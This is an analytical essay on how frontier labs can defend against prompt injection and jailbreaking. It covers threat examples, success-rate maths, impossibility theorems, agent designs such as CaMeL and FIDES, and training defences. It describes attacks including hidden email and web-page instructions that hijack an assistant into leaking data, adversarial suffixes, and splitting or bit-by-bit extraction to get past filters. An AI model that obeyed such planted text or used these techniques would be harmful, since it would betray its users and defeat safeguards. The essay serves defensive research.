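# What frontier AI labs should do about prompt injection and jailbreaking in their own models and products

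## Prompt injection, jailbreaking and who can defend against them

A large language model is a program that, after training on vast amounts of text, continues whatever text it receives. Its developer then trains it further to follow instructions and to refuse certain ones, such as requests for help in making a weapon. Prompt injection and jailbreaking are two ways of defeating this training. In a jailbreak, someone, usually the user, words a request so that it gets past the refusals. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material the model will read, hoping that the model will act on them against its user or developer. Responsibility for responding falls first on the frontier labs, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that build the strongest models. These labs now also sell agents, which are models that use tools to browse the web, send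 email or run code.

Suppose an assistant can search, summarise and send its owner's email, and a stranger sends the owner a message telling the assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. When the owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the hostile message along with the rest, and if the attack works, it forwards the figures. The owner did nothing wrong and may never open the message. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a similar attack in which the attacker obtains the owner's bank statements.

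In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, and no one else takes part. For example, a user asks for working instructions for a poison, the model refuses, and the user keeps disguising the request in new ways until the model answers. The user gets what they wanted, and the people at risk are outside the conversation.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) makes the same distinction. Its taxonomy of attacks classes a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user, who wants to get round restrictions on the model's output, including those meant to protect other people. An indirect prompt injection comes from a third party who controls something the model will read, such as a web page, file or email, and the primary user is often the victim. NIST also uses the term "direct" prompt injection for cases where the user types the hostile text. Much of this is jailbreaking, but some of it fits neither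 category. For example, a customer who tricks a shop's chatbot into revealing its confidential instructions is attacking the shop. When deciding who should do what, it helps more to ask who is attacking and who gets hurt than which label applies.

### Where the two attacks came from

The company Preamble privately reported the injection flaw to OpenAI in May 2022, according to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026). The flaw became public that September, when the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples of passages that made GPT-3 abandon the task of translating them. A day later, the programmer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022).

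Programs query databases in a language called SQL. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a query, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will run it. The fix is to send the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why. A model receives a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The owner's request and the stranger's email are both in that sequence, with no enforced boundary between them, so David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed.

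In Goodside's examples, the hostile text went straight into the prompt. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker can instead leave text where the victim's model will fetch it, without any access to the victim's system. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in a user's browser. Instructions on the page, invisible to a human reader, changed what the chatbot did. They also foresaw the email case, including a version in which the hijacked assistant emails the planted instructions to other people, so the attack spreads like a computer worm.

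Jailbreaks in those years were written by hand, and each took some ingenuity. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the work in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program searched for a string of characters that made small open models comply with a forbidden request when added to it. Strings tuned on many requests and several models at once also worked on commercial chatbots whose internals the researchers could not see. Success varied widely, with rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude. Those models are now outdated, but the terms "universal" and "transferable" are still used. An attack is transferable if it works on models other than the one that produced it. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour. It matters because a dangerous project needs many answers, and someone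 with a universal jailbreak doesn't have to find a new trick for each question and can share the technique with others.

Willison argued in a 2024 post that prompt injection was far more serious than jailbreaking. He reasoned that a jailbreak typically produced an embarrassing screenshot, and criminals had plenty of other sources of information, whereas an attacker using injection could do whatever the application could do. His point about injection has held up, but his point about jailbreaks depends on how much a model adds to what a criminal could find anyway, so it may not hold for models stronger than those of early 2024.

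### Where a defence can sit, and who controls it

Developers start by training a model to refuse harmful requests. They can also train it to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources (system, developer, user, tool output) to determine which instruction the model should follow when two conflict. An email from a stranger should rank last. This training changes what the model tends to do, but it doesn't create a boundary between instructions and data.

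A safety classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. OpenAI says it runs such monitors in addition to training its models because it can update them quickly when a new attack appears. A classifier trained on jailbreaks may miss prompt injections. It learns to look for requests that are suspicious in themselves, such as a question about poison, while an injected request to forward the sales figures looks like ordinary office work and is wrong only because of who made it. Willison therefore warned against buying injection detectors that vendors had trained on jailbreaks.

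The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles the prompt, runs the tools and keeps the memory. Because every action passes through the harness, it can log actions, hold them for the owner's approval, or confine them to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where mistakes do little damage.

Permissions limit what the agent can reach. The email attack needs an assistant that reads strangers' messages, sees the private inbox and can send mail out. If the assistant can write only to approved recipients, it cannot send the figures to the attacker, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. This protection differs in kind from the first two. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, separates probabilistic controls such as classifiers, which lower an attacker's chances, from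 deterministic ones such as permissions, which hold whatever the model does. The restriction also makes the assistant less useful, because it cannot write to new people.

The last layer, account monitoring, shows most clearly why the two attacks need separate treatment. A jailbreaker needs an account, so a company can watch for repeated attempts, check identities and ban people. NIST lists all three as defences. In the email case, the account belongs to the victim, so banning it would add to the harm. Monitoring still has some value against injection because attackers may test their attacks on the same service, and OpenAI lists catching such tests as one use of its monitors.

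Confirmation prompts have the opposite pattern. They give an honest owner a chance to stop the email, but a jailbreaker will approve every step.

Different parties hold these layers:

| Layer | Model developer | Company deploying the model | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Full control | Some further training, where the developer allows it | None |
| Safety classifiers | Runs its own | Can add others | None |
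| Software around the model | Only in its own products | Builds it or buys it | A few settings |
| Permissions | Only in its own products | Sets the outer limits | Grants or withholds within them |
| Account monitoring | Sees its direct customers | Sees its own users | None |

The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility in a similar way. Developers should anticipate how others will deploy their models and keep working on defences against injection. Deployers should sandbox agents, limit their access, monitor them and, where appropriate, keep audit logs. Users decide what to entrust to an agent, and the Forum notes that the possible damage grows with the permissions they grant. The Forum also gives a role to the firms that supply tools and harnesses, and to the sites that agents visit. It says guidance for each party should fit the layers that party controls.

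The Forum's rule is sensible, but it also suits the Forum's members, since sharing responsibility moves part of the burden to their customers. That is fair when the customer is a separate company, because a lab that rents out a model cannot see into the customer's email system or decide which folders the assistant may open. The lab can still be expected to say plainly how often attacks get through, because the customer can't choose sensible permissions without knowing that.

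This argument doesn't apply to a lab's own agents, because the lab is both the model developer and the deployer, the first two columns of the table. OpenAI trained the models behind ChatGPT, and it also runs ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and the coding tool Codex. Its 2025 account of its defences covers both roles. As developer, it lists training and monitors. As deployer, it lists sandboxes, approval of certain links, a mode in which the agent works without being logged in to the user's accounts, and a pause before purchases. If the model in such a product turns out to be easy to fool, the lab can't blame a separate deployer for failing to narrow the permissions, because it could have done so itself.

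Users can also help defend against prompt injection. OpenAI advises them to give agents specific tasks, check each confirmation carefully and watch the agent while it works on a banking site. This is good advice, but labs can't rely on it much. The lab designed the confirmation screen and chose the default settings, and the Forum itself concedes that people may click through approvals without reading them, which creates only the appearance of oversight. Users can reasonably be held responsible for granting access that a product clearly explained, but it is much harder to hold them responsible for missing hidden text in an email they never opened.

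### Attack success rates and repeated attempts

The usual measure of these defences is the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks (or of attacked scenarios) in which the attacker reaches the goal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of these rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. A rate has a definite meaning only once the tester has fixed what counts as success, which harmful goals are in the pool, and what the attacker may know and do. The paper likens the common mistake of comparing rates measured differently to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

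The number of attempts is where this goes wrong most often. Many tests give the attacker several tries at each goal and count the goal as reached if any try works. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$. All of $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

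$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p$ at 1%, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. That chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt, reaches 63% at 100 and exceeds 99% at 500. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of 90 attempts, which raise the same 1% to about 60%. Two testers could therefore correctly report 1% and 60% for the same system, if one counts a single attempt and the other counts 90. To hold the attacker to a 1% chance over 100 attempts, a defender must cut $p$ to about 0.01%, a hundredfold improvement.

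In the email case, the 100 attempts could be 100 messages to one inbox or one message to each of 100 inboxes. Either would suit an attacker who doesn't care whose figures they get.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is only approximately true. An attacker who sees why one message failed will write a better one, so $p$ rises from try to try and the formula understates the danger. The formula overstates the danger if the attacker repeats a failed prompt word for word and the model is set to run without randomness, because the model gives the same answer every time.

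Requests also differ in difficulty, so an average $p$ can mislead. Suppose an attacker makes 100 tries at each of 100 harmful requests. If every try has a 1% chance of success, the attacker will get about 63 of the requests on average. If one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but the attacker gets only one, no matter how many tries they make. Real pools lie between these extremes. If the tries at each request are independent, putting the average into the formula never understates the result for a mixed pool, but it may overstate it badly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found this pattern in data on repeated sampling, including repeated jailbreak attempts. The chance of total failure on any single problem shrank exponentially with the number of tries. The average shortfall from full success across a whole set usually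 shrank much more slowly, as a power law, because the set contained many problems with tiny chances of success on any one try. One small model, Llama 3 8B, had no such tail of very hard problems and didn't show the slow decline.

Defenders can also act on $k$. NIST mentions limits on how many queries a user may make, and David C points out that an attacker will probably have to hone an attack, so failed tool calls in the logs may give early warning. This is fairly straightforward against a jailbreaker with one account but harder against hostile email, because the attempts may be spread over thousands of inboxes whose owners each see one odd message at most. Only the company running the assistant, which is the lab itself when a lab sells its own email agent, is in a position to see them all.

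## What theory says can be guaranteed

Reducing an attacker's chance of success per attempt, or the number of attempts, makes a successful attack less likely, but the fix for SQL injection rules the attack out by keeping commands and data apart. David C observes that the fixes for several other old software flaws work the same way. The machine already handles commands and data differently, and the fix enforces that difference. Developers can train a language model to rank its instructions, mark untrusted passages for it, or screen its input for attacks, but the underlying technology has no difference between commands and data for these measures to enforce.

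David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its high privileges on the outsider's behalf. In the email example, the assistant can read the whole inbox and the stranger can't, so the stranger gets the assistant to fetch the sales figures. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore assume that an attacker can use all of the model's tools, then work out the worst that could follow and look for another technology if that would be intolerable.

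This explains why nobody can base a guarantee on the model's architecture, but it doesn't prove that a well-trained model must sometimes fail. Two groups of researchers tried to prove something like that in 2023.

### Two impossibility results

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a blend of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. They suppose that every sentence has a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. Before anyone prompts it, the model produces text with probabilities

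$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+,$$

where $P_-$ is the bad source, $P_+$ the good one and $\alpha$ the weight of the bad one. Training a model to refuse makes $\alpha$ small. The crucial assumption is that it never makes $\alpha$ zero.

A prompt changes these weights. If the bad source would be much likelier than the good one to produce the text of the prompt, the prompt counts as evidence that the bad source is at work, and the model continues accordingly. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the bad source after a prompt $s$ are

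$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

Wolf and colleagues call the sources distinguishable if, for text drawn from the bad source, the logarithm of the second fraction grows on average by more than some fixed $\beta$ with every sentence. The odds then become even after at most about $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ sentences, and the bad source soon takes over. They also assume that the bad source's average score never rises above some negative number $\gamma$, whatever text comes first. Given all this, they prove that some prompt of

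$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$, for any positive $\epsilon$.

Because $\alpha$ enters only through its logarithm, making bad behaviour rarer only slightly lengthens the prompt needed to elicit it. Wolf and colleagues estimated from experiments on Meta's Llama models that $\log(1/\alpha)$ is between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ is between 5 and 20. With illustrative values of 20 and 10, the bad source has a weight of about one in 485 million, yet two sentences are enough to even the odds. Training that made the weight a thousand times smaller would add only 0.7 of a sentence. When the researchers prompted a Llama 2 chat model in this way, it began behaving badly after roughly three sentences, about as many as the theory predicted. They also estimated that $\beta$ was five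 times larger in the chat model than in the same model before its safety training. They therefore conjectured that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out.

How much this means for a current model depends on the theorem's assumptions. Any distribution can be written as a blend of two, so that assumption always holds. The restrictive assumptions are that the two sources are distinguishable and that the bad one stays bad. A model that went back to refusing after any amount of hostile text would contain no such bad source, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it. Experiments would have to show whether today's models come close to that, and tests of traits such as agreeableness on a 2023 model can't settle the question.

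The theorem also applies to a model without input or output filters or a limit on prompt length. Wolf and colleagues note that capping prompt length could in principle protect a well-aligned model. They built their hostile prompts using a copy of the model that they had trained to misbehave, and an outsider can't make such a copy directly when a lab keeps its weights private. The score measures the behavior shown in the next sentence, not whether the sentence is correct. A model that hasn't learned how to make a poison can't supply a working recipe, even if a prompt gets it to comply.

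A lab could respond by filtering the model's output. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines the limits of filters that judge a text by its meaning. It starts from Rice's theorem, a classical result in computer science, which implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will behave in some forbidden way. So no filter can recognise all malicious code. Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, but the paper points to the trouble antivirus software has with real programs.

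Glukhov and colleagues next prove a result about disguised text. Suppose the filter checks only the model's answer, the model can encrypt what it writes, and the user may hold a key that the filter lacks. Any innocent-looking answer might then be a forbidden text in disguise, so a filter that has to block forbidden texts in every disguise the user could undo must block everything or nothing. The proof depends on this very demanding rule. A filter that also checks the request may detect the instruction to disguise the answer, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that the strict result doesn't cover such a filter.

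The argument that matters most for a lab doesn't depend on users disguising their requests. A user can split a forbidden task into parts that are harmless on their own, ask for each part in a separate conversation, and put the answers together. For example, the functions inside a piece of ransomware may each have ordinary uses. A filter that judges one conversation at a time will miss this, because no single conversation contains anything forbidden.

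An attacker who splits a dangerous project into separate requests still has to know how the parts fit together, which limits the attack a good deal. In the extreme case, the parts are single letters of the alphabet. A model will supply any letter, but someone who can arrange the letters into a recipe already has the recipe. Splitting helps most when the parts are hard to produce but easy to assemble. A lab should therefore ask which part an attacker couldn't manage alone and consider restricting it even where it looks innocent, although this would also hinder honest users who need it.

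Glukhov and colleagues extend the argument to a model that is allowed to give only two different answers. A user could still extract a forbidden text one bit at a time, starting a new conversation for each bit. At eight bits a character, a text of 6,000 characters (about a thousand words) would take 48,000 conversations. The filter fails completely in theory, but a company that monitors its accounts has a good chance of noticing 48,000 nearly identical requests. Glukhov and colleagues similarly want labs to treat the problem as one of computer security, where "unsolvable" problems are common and access controls and monitoring keep the risk down.

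Training and filtering are still useful despite both results. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, shows that by this autumn resistance to injection had improved by a large and worthwhile amount, but was not guaranteed. Attacks written in advance had stopped working on frontier models by mid-2025, and fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a public contest among human attackers now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. A stronger automated attacker still fooled even the most robust models tested, although the Gemini models' outside protections were switched off.

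For jailbreaks, labs may have to settle for improvements of this kind, because the harm lies in the answer itself and the person asking for it is the user the system is meant to serve. Glukhov and colleagues describe a model that accepts and returns only texts its provider has approved in advance. This is the closest they come to complete control, and it makes the model little more than a lookup table. Injection is easier to control because the harm usually comes through an action, which ordinary software can block.

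### Limits on what an agent may combine

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison named three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way of sending data out. He had little faith in products that claim to detect "95% of attacks", a rate he called a failing grade in web security. His doubt is justified because attackers can try repeatedly. If each hostile message has a 5% chance of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the attacker has a better than even chance of at least one success by the fourteenth attempt. The protection gained by removing one of the three capabilities doesn't depend on the detection rate.

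The email assistant has all three capabilities, and removing any one of them stops the theft of the sales figures. Restricting it to a list of approved recipients removes the third. For the other two, the Frontier Model Forum suggests limiting the assistant to mail from trusted senders or narrowing its access to the inbox.

Of the three, the ability to send data out is the hardest to remove, because almost any internet access provides it. A tool that fetches a web page, loads an image or offers the user a link can leak stolen data in the URL. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such leaks, including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack. The vendors mostly fixed them quickly by blocking the specific channel used. The Forum describes a more general defense that some developers have built, which stops an agent from automatically opening any URL that isn't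 already publicly indexed, so that an attacker can't make one up to carry stolen data.

Users can also create the dangerous combination themselves by connecting a mail tool from one supplier to a web tool from another. Willison concludes that vendors can't protect these users, who must avoid the combination on their own. But labs still bear some responsibility, because a lab that runs the agent can see which tools a user has connected. It can at least warn the user when they add the third capability, or turn one of the three off by default.

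Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", also from 2025, limits an agent to at most two of the three properties in any session that doesn't require human approval, according to a conference talk by the security researcher Ariel Fogel, reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026). Fogel thought both this rule and Willison's were useful for limiting damage but were not complete defences, and said that research had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties present.

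The trifecta is a theory of data theft and doesn't cover sabotage. A hostile message can still cause an assistant that can't write to outsiders to delete its owner's mail or put a false figure in a report. The word "session" also needs care. The Forum warns that planted instructions can stay in an agent's memory and resurface much later. Suppose an agent reads strangers' mail on Monday, then opens private files and writes to outsiders on Tuesday. It appears to obey the rule on both days, but if it carries Monday's notes into Tuesday, it has all three properties at once.

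David C describes a finer-grained rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, a stranger who emails a user shouldn't be able to search the user's inbox, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. Applied strictly, this rule would leave an email assistant unable to do much after opening its first message. Most of the theoretical work since 2025 has tried to keep this protection while making the assistant more useful.

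### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from a similar principle, that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can give reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences rely on current language models. They therefore ask which narrower agents people can build now that are both useful and resistant to prompt injection, and they propose six designs.

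| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through those results, since the model doesn't read them |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change the content that goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate, restricted model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get the wrong answer about its own document |
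| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads untrusted text and hands back results that the planner can't open | Corrupt those results |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a complete program that calls the tools and the tool-less model | Corrupt the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the step taken before the deletion |

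Context minimisation is meant to defend against hostile users. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine a customer who tries to get a car dealer's chatbot to offer a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database query and deletes the customer's words before the model writes a reply from the results.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is a code-then-execute design. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends it and explains its parts. To see how the parts fit together in the email assistant, suppose the owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and the message about the sales figures is in the inbox.

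CaMeL first gives a planning model only the owner's request. The planner writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with steps to fetch the messages, get a summary of them and show it to the owner. No model has read any of the mail yet, so the stranger cannot influence which steps the program contains.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. To get the summary, it passes the messages to a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools. This model may well follow the stranger's instruction, but it can't search the inbox or send anything. Its output goes into a variable, and the planner doesn't take instructions from that output. The program has no step that sends mail, so the figures aren't sent.

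A fixed plan is not enough if it involves sending something. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the mail and tell him that the meeting is at three. The program fetches the messages, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the note. If the stranger plants a message that gives the stranger's own address as Bob's, the program can follow the owner's plan exactly and still send the note to the stranger.

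CaMeL addresses this by labeling every value with where it came from and who may read it. The supposed address for Bob is labeled as coming from the untrusted mail. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, its arguments and their labels. One policy might accept only recipients from a trusted source, such as the owner's request, which would stop the note. Another might check the permitted readers, so that the sales figures couldn't go to an outsider even if the owner had typed in the address. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox. If the sandbox permits email, a hijacked agent can still put sensitive data in a plausible message, whereas a check on the data's origin can catch it.

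CaMeL runs these checks only as it reaches each call, and it has no general way to express a rule about the whole run. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a security team's agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan lacks the approval step, CaMeL detects this only at the end of a long investigation. Their extension, CaMeLoT, translates the program into a finite set of states before anything runs, then uses a model checker to test every possible path through those states against such rules. When a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns it to the planner, which tries to repair the program. The translation simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT will sometimes reject a safe plan. CaMeL's run-time checks still enforce rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular file.

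Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), also relies on labels. Its planning model chooses one step at a time, as ordinary agents do, rather than fixing a plan at the start. Whenever a tool returns something less trustworthy than what is already in the planner's context, FIDES puts it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.

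The labels combine by simple rules. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cat may read a text made from both. For trust, anyone who could have written either document instead counts as a possible author of the text. Two policies cover most cases. A consequential action may go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced it, and information may go only to people entitled to read it. A designer can relax the first policy for particular arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but letting the body of the message draw on a web search.

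Working step by step helps with tasks in which the next action depends on what the agent finds. Costa and colleagues give the example of a request to check the latest emails for a meeting invitation and add any invitation to the calendar. FIDES can query a model that has no tools about whether there is an invitation and accept only yes or no, so the planner receives just one bit of untrusted information. An attacker can change the answer and cause an unwanted calendar entry, but can hardly fit an instruction into one bit.

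### The price in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues measured what this protection costs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker's goals, and the tester pairs each task with every goal in the same setting. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model and no attack under way, the agents completed these percentages of the ordinary tasks:

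| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, policies enforced | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, policies enforced | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The unprotected agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four settings. Enforcing the policies on the same agent cut that to 42%, because they blocked most further actions once it had read any untrusted text. FIDES raised the rate to 50%.

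By Costa and colleagues' count, 152 injections succeeded against the unprotected agent and none against any agent with the policies enforced. But AgentDojo came without labels, so the researchers marked as untrusted every field that at least one of its attacks used. A company labelling real mail doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. AgentDojo's own scoring also still recorded three successes against FIDES. The researchers discounted such cases on the grounds that the policies had in fact blocked the action, that the policies permitted it, or that the attack had only altered some text.

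Costa and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as modest, and one of their headline figures is a drop of only 6.3%. They measured that drop on a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, with the policy checks switched off. The figure therefore reflects how much the extra machinery hinders the planner, but not the tasks that the policies block.

Better models will probably reduce the losses caused by planner mistakes, but not those caused by the policies. GPT-4o and o1 both date from 2024, and GPT-4o often muddled its variables or made needless calls that spoiled its own permissions. Better models make fewer such mistakes. With o1 and the policies on, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%. But a better planner still can't complete a task that the policy forbids. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what a defence against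 injection is meant to prevent. Costa and colleagues classed about 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks as depending on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of workspace tasks and 10% of travel tasks. Some of these tasks may be recoverable, because the version they tested left out the yes-or-no device.

A lab could therefore offer strong protection with little loss of usefulness for some kinds of work, but only with a large loss for others. This is a reason to decide product by product, and it weakens any general claim that such designs sacrifice too much usefulness. AgentDojo can still measure that loss, but it is now a much weaker test of security because, as Kurakin and colleagues note, frontier models have resisted its fixed attacks since autumn 2025.

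### What the guarantees leave out

All these designs protect the choice of actions better than they protect the content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that sends the day's schedule to the user's boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add a recipient or a new step, but it can change the message the boss receives. An attacker can also use an email to instruct FIDES's quarantined model to return an empty summary. If the owner acts on a false summary, say by paying an invoice to the wrong account, the attacker has succeeded without hijacking the assistant. A stricter policy could require trusted content as well as a trusted recipient, but then the assistant couldn't pass on a summary of a stranger's mail.

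The guarantees also depend on correct labels and policies. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. They note that a company might mark a document as trusted if it passes an injection detector, but warn that this can weaken the guarantee. The protection then depends again on a model's judgement. *Operationalizing CaMeL* finds a separate weakness in CaMeL's Python-like language, some features of which make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

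Information can also escape through the agent's choices. If an assistant writes to the legal department only when it finds a certain word in a private file, anyone who sees that it wrote learns something about the file. FIDES tracks data that moves directly from one place to another, but not this kind of inference. Noninterference, the classical standard, would rule out such leaks by requiring that nothing an outsider sees depend on a secret. Costa and colleagues rejected that standard as too restrictive, because the agent could do almost nothing visible after reading private data.

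*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes a standard that a useful agent could meet. The standard compares the agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same controls, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the twin. Suppose an owner lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If a stranger gets the calendar by injection, the agent hasn't violated the standard, because the twin would have sent it in response to an honest request. But the agent fails if the injection gets the stranger her password reset code, which the twin would never have sent.

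Dongol then gives a computer-checked proof that one simple control meets this standard. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the control permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call. This works for any plan and wherever the attacker puts the instructions. The proof assumes that each injected instruction amounts to a single tool call, that secrets don't affect when the model obeys, and that the attacker sees what the agent sends and in what order but not exactly when. Locking the tools later, after the agent reads the stranger's email but before it opens a secret file, isn't enough because the agent may still hold private data from an earlier session.

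An assistant under this control can't reply to a message after reading it. The test for relative security doesn't measure that loss, because the twin is under the same control and can't reply either. Dongol points out that a monitor that refuses every call passes trivially. Any lab that advertises such a guarantee should therefore publish the task completion rate with it.

Asking the owner to approve each reply would restore the ability to answer, but whether this is safe depends on what the approval covers. If it covers the next use of the "send" tool, an injected instruction can use that approval to send a different message containing private data. Approving the exact message prevents this. A small leak remains, but only an attacker who can time the replies precisely could use it to learn whether a secret happens to match the approved text.

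These proofs cover leaks of data. Dongol leaves out attacks that make an agent do damage without revealing anything, systems of several agents, and tools whose answers an attacker can tailor to the query, such as a search engine the attacker runs. The proofs also leave out agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, because without a plan fixed in advance there is no twin to compare them with. The ordinary agent loop works this way, and much of the appeal of a general-purpose agent is that it can decide what to do next from what it has just read. The Frontier Model Forum counts CaMeL among the deterministic controls developers have devised, but it describes the mechanism without naming a product that uses it. Today a lab could most credibly offer a guarantee for a restricted mode, in which the agent settles its plan before it opens the mail and the lab states which policies apply.

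## Experiments on training models to resist attack

Most agents don't run in such a restricted mode, so their safety depends heavily on how often the model follows instructions it shouldn't. Training can lower that rate. A developer runs the model through many conversations containing attacks and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make good responses more likely. The results depend mainly on where the attacks come from and which responses the developer counts as good.

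### Teaching a model which text to obey

In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow an instruction hierarchy with two kinds of examples. In the first, they split a request into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy, and taught the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. In the second, lower-ranked text contradicted a higher-ranked source, and they taught the model to answer as if it had never seen that text. An email assistant trained this way should write the same summary whether or not the inbox contains an instruction from a stranger. Without the first kind of example, a model could learn to ignore every lower-ranked source, including the helpful ones.

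The security researcher Johann Rehberger tested an early public version of the instruction hierarchy in GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and found that it did little to stop common injection techniques, as Willison reported in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*. Rehberger advised developers not to rely on system instructions alone to protect data or control sensitive tools.

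SecAlign, a method from researchers at Berkeley and Meta, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same input. The input keeps the user's instruction and the outside data in separately marked fields, and the data contains an injection. One answer, $y^+$, does what the user asked, and the other, $y^-$, obeys the injection. Direct preference optimisation, the training technique SecAlign uses, then minimises

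$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability that the original model assigns to it. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The quantity shrinks as the good answer becomes more probable relative to the bad one. Because every comparison involves an injection, training on them doesn't teach the model what to do when a tool returns an instruction it should follow.

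OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in late 2024 to help reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, resist jailbreaks. The developers first gave a model a written safety policy with each request and kept the answers whose reasoning applied the policy well. They then trained the model on those answers with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it had to recall the rules itself. In a second phase, they used reinforcement learning, with rewards from a grading model that could see the policy. The hope is that the model will recognize when a disguised request falls under a rule it knows, even if the wording is unlike anything in the training data.

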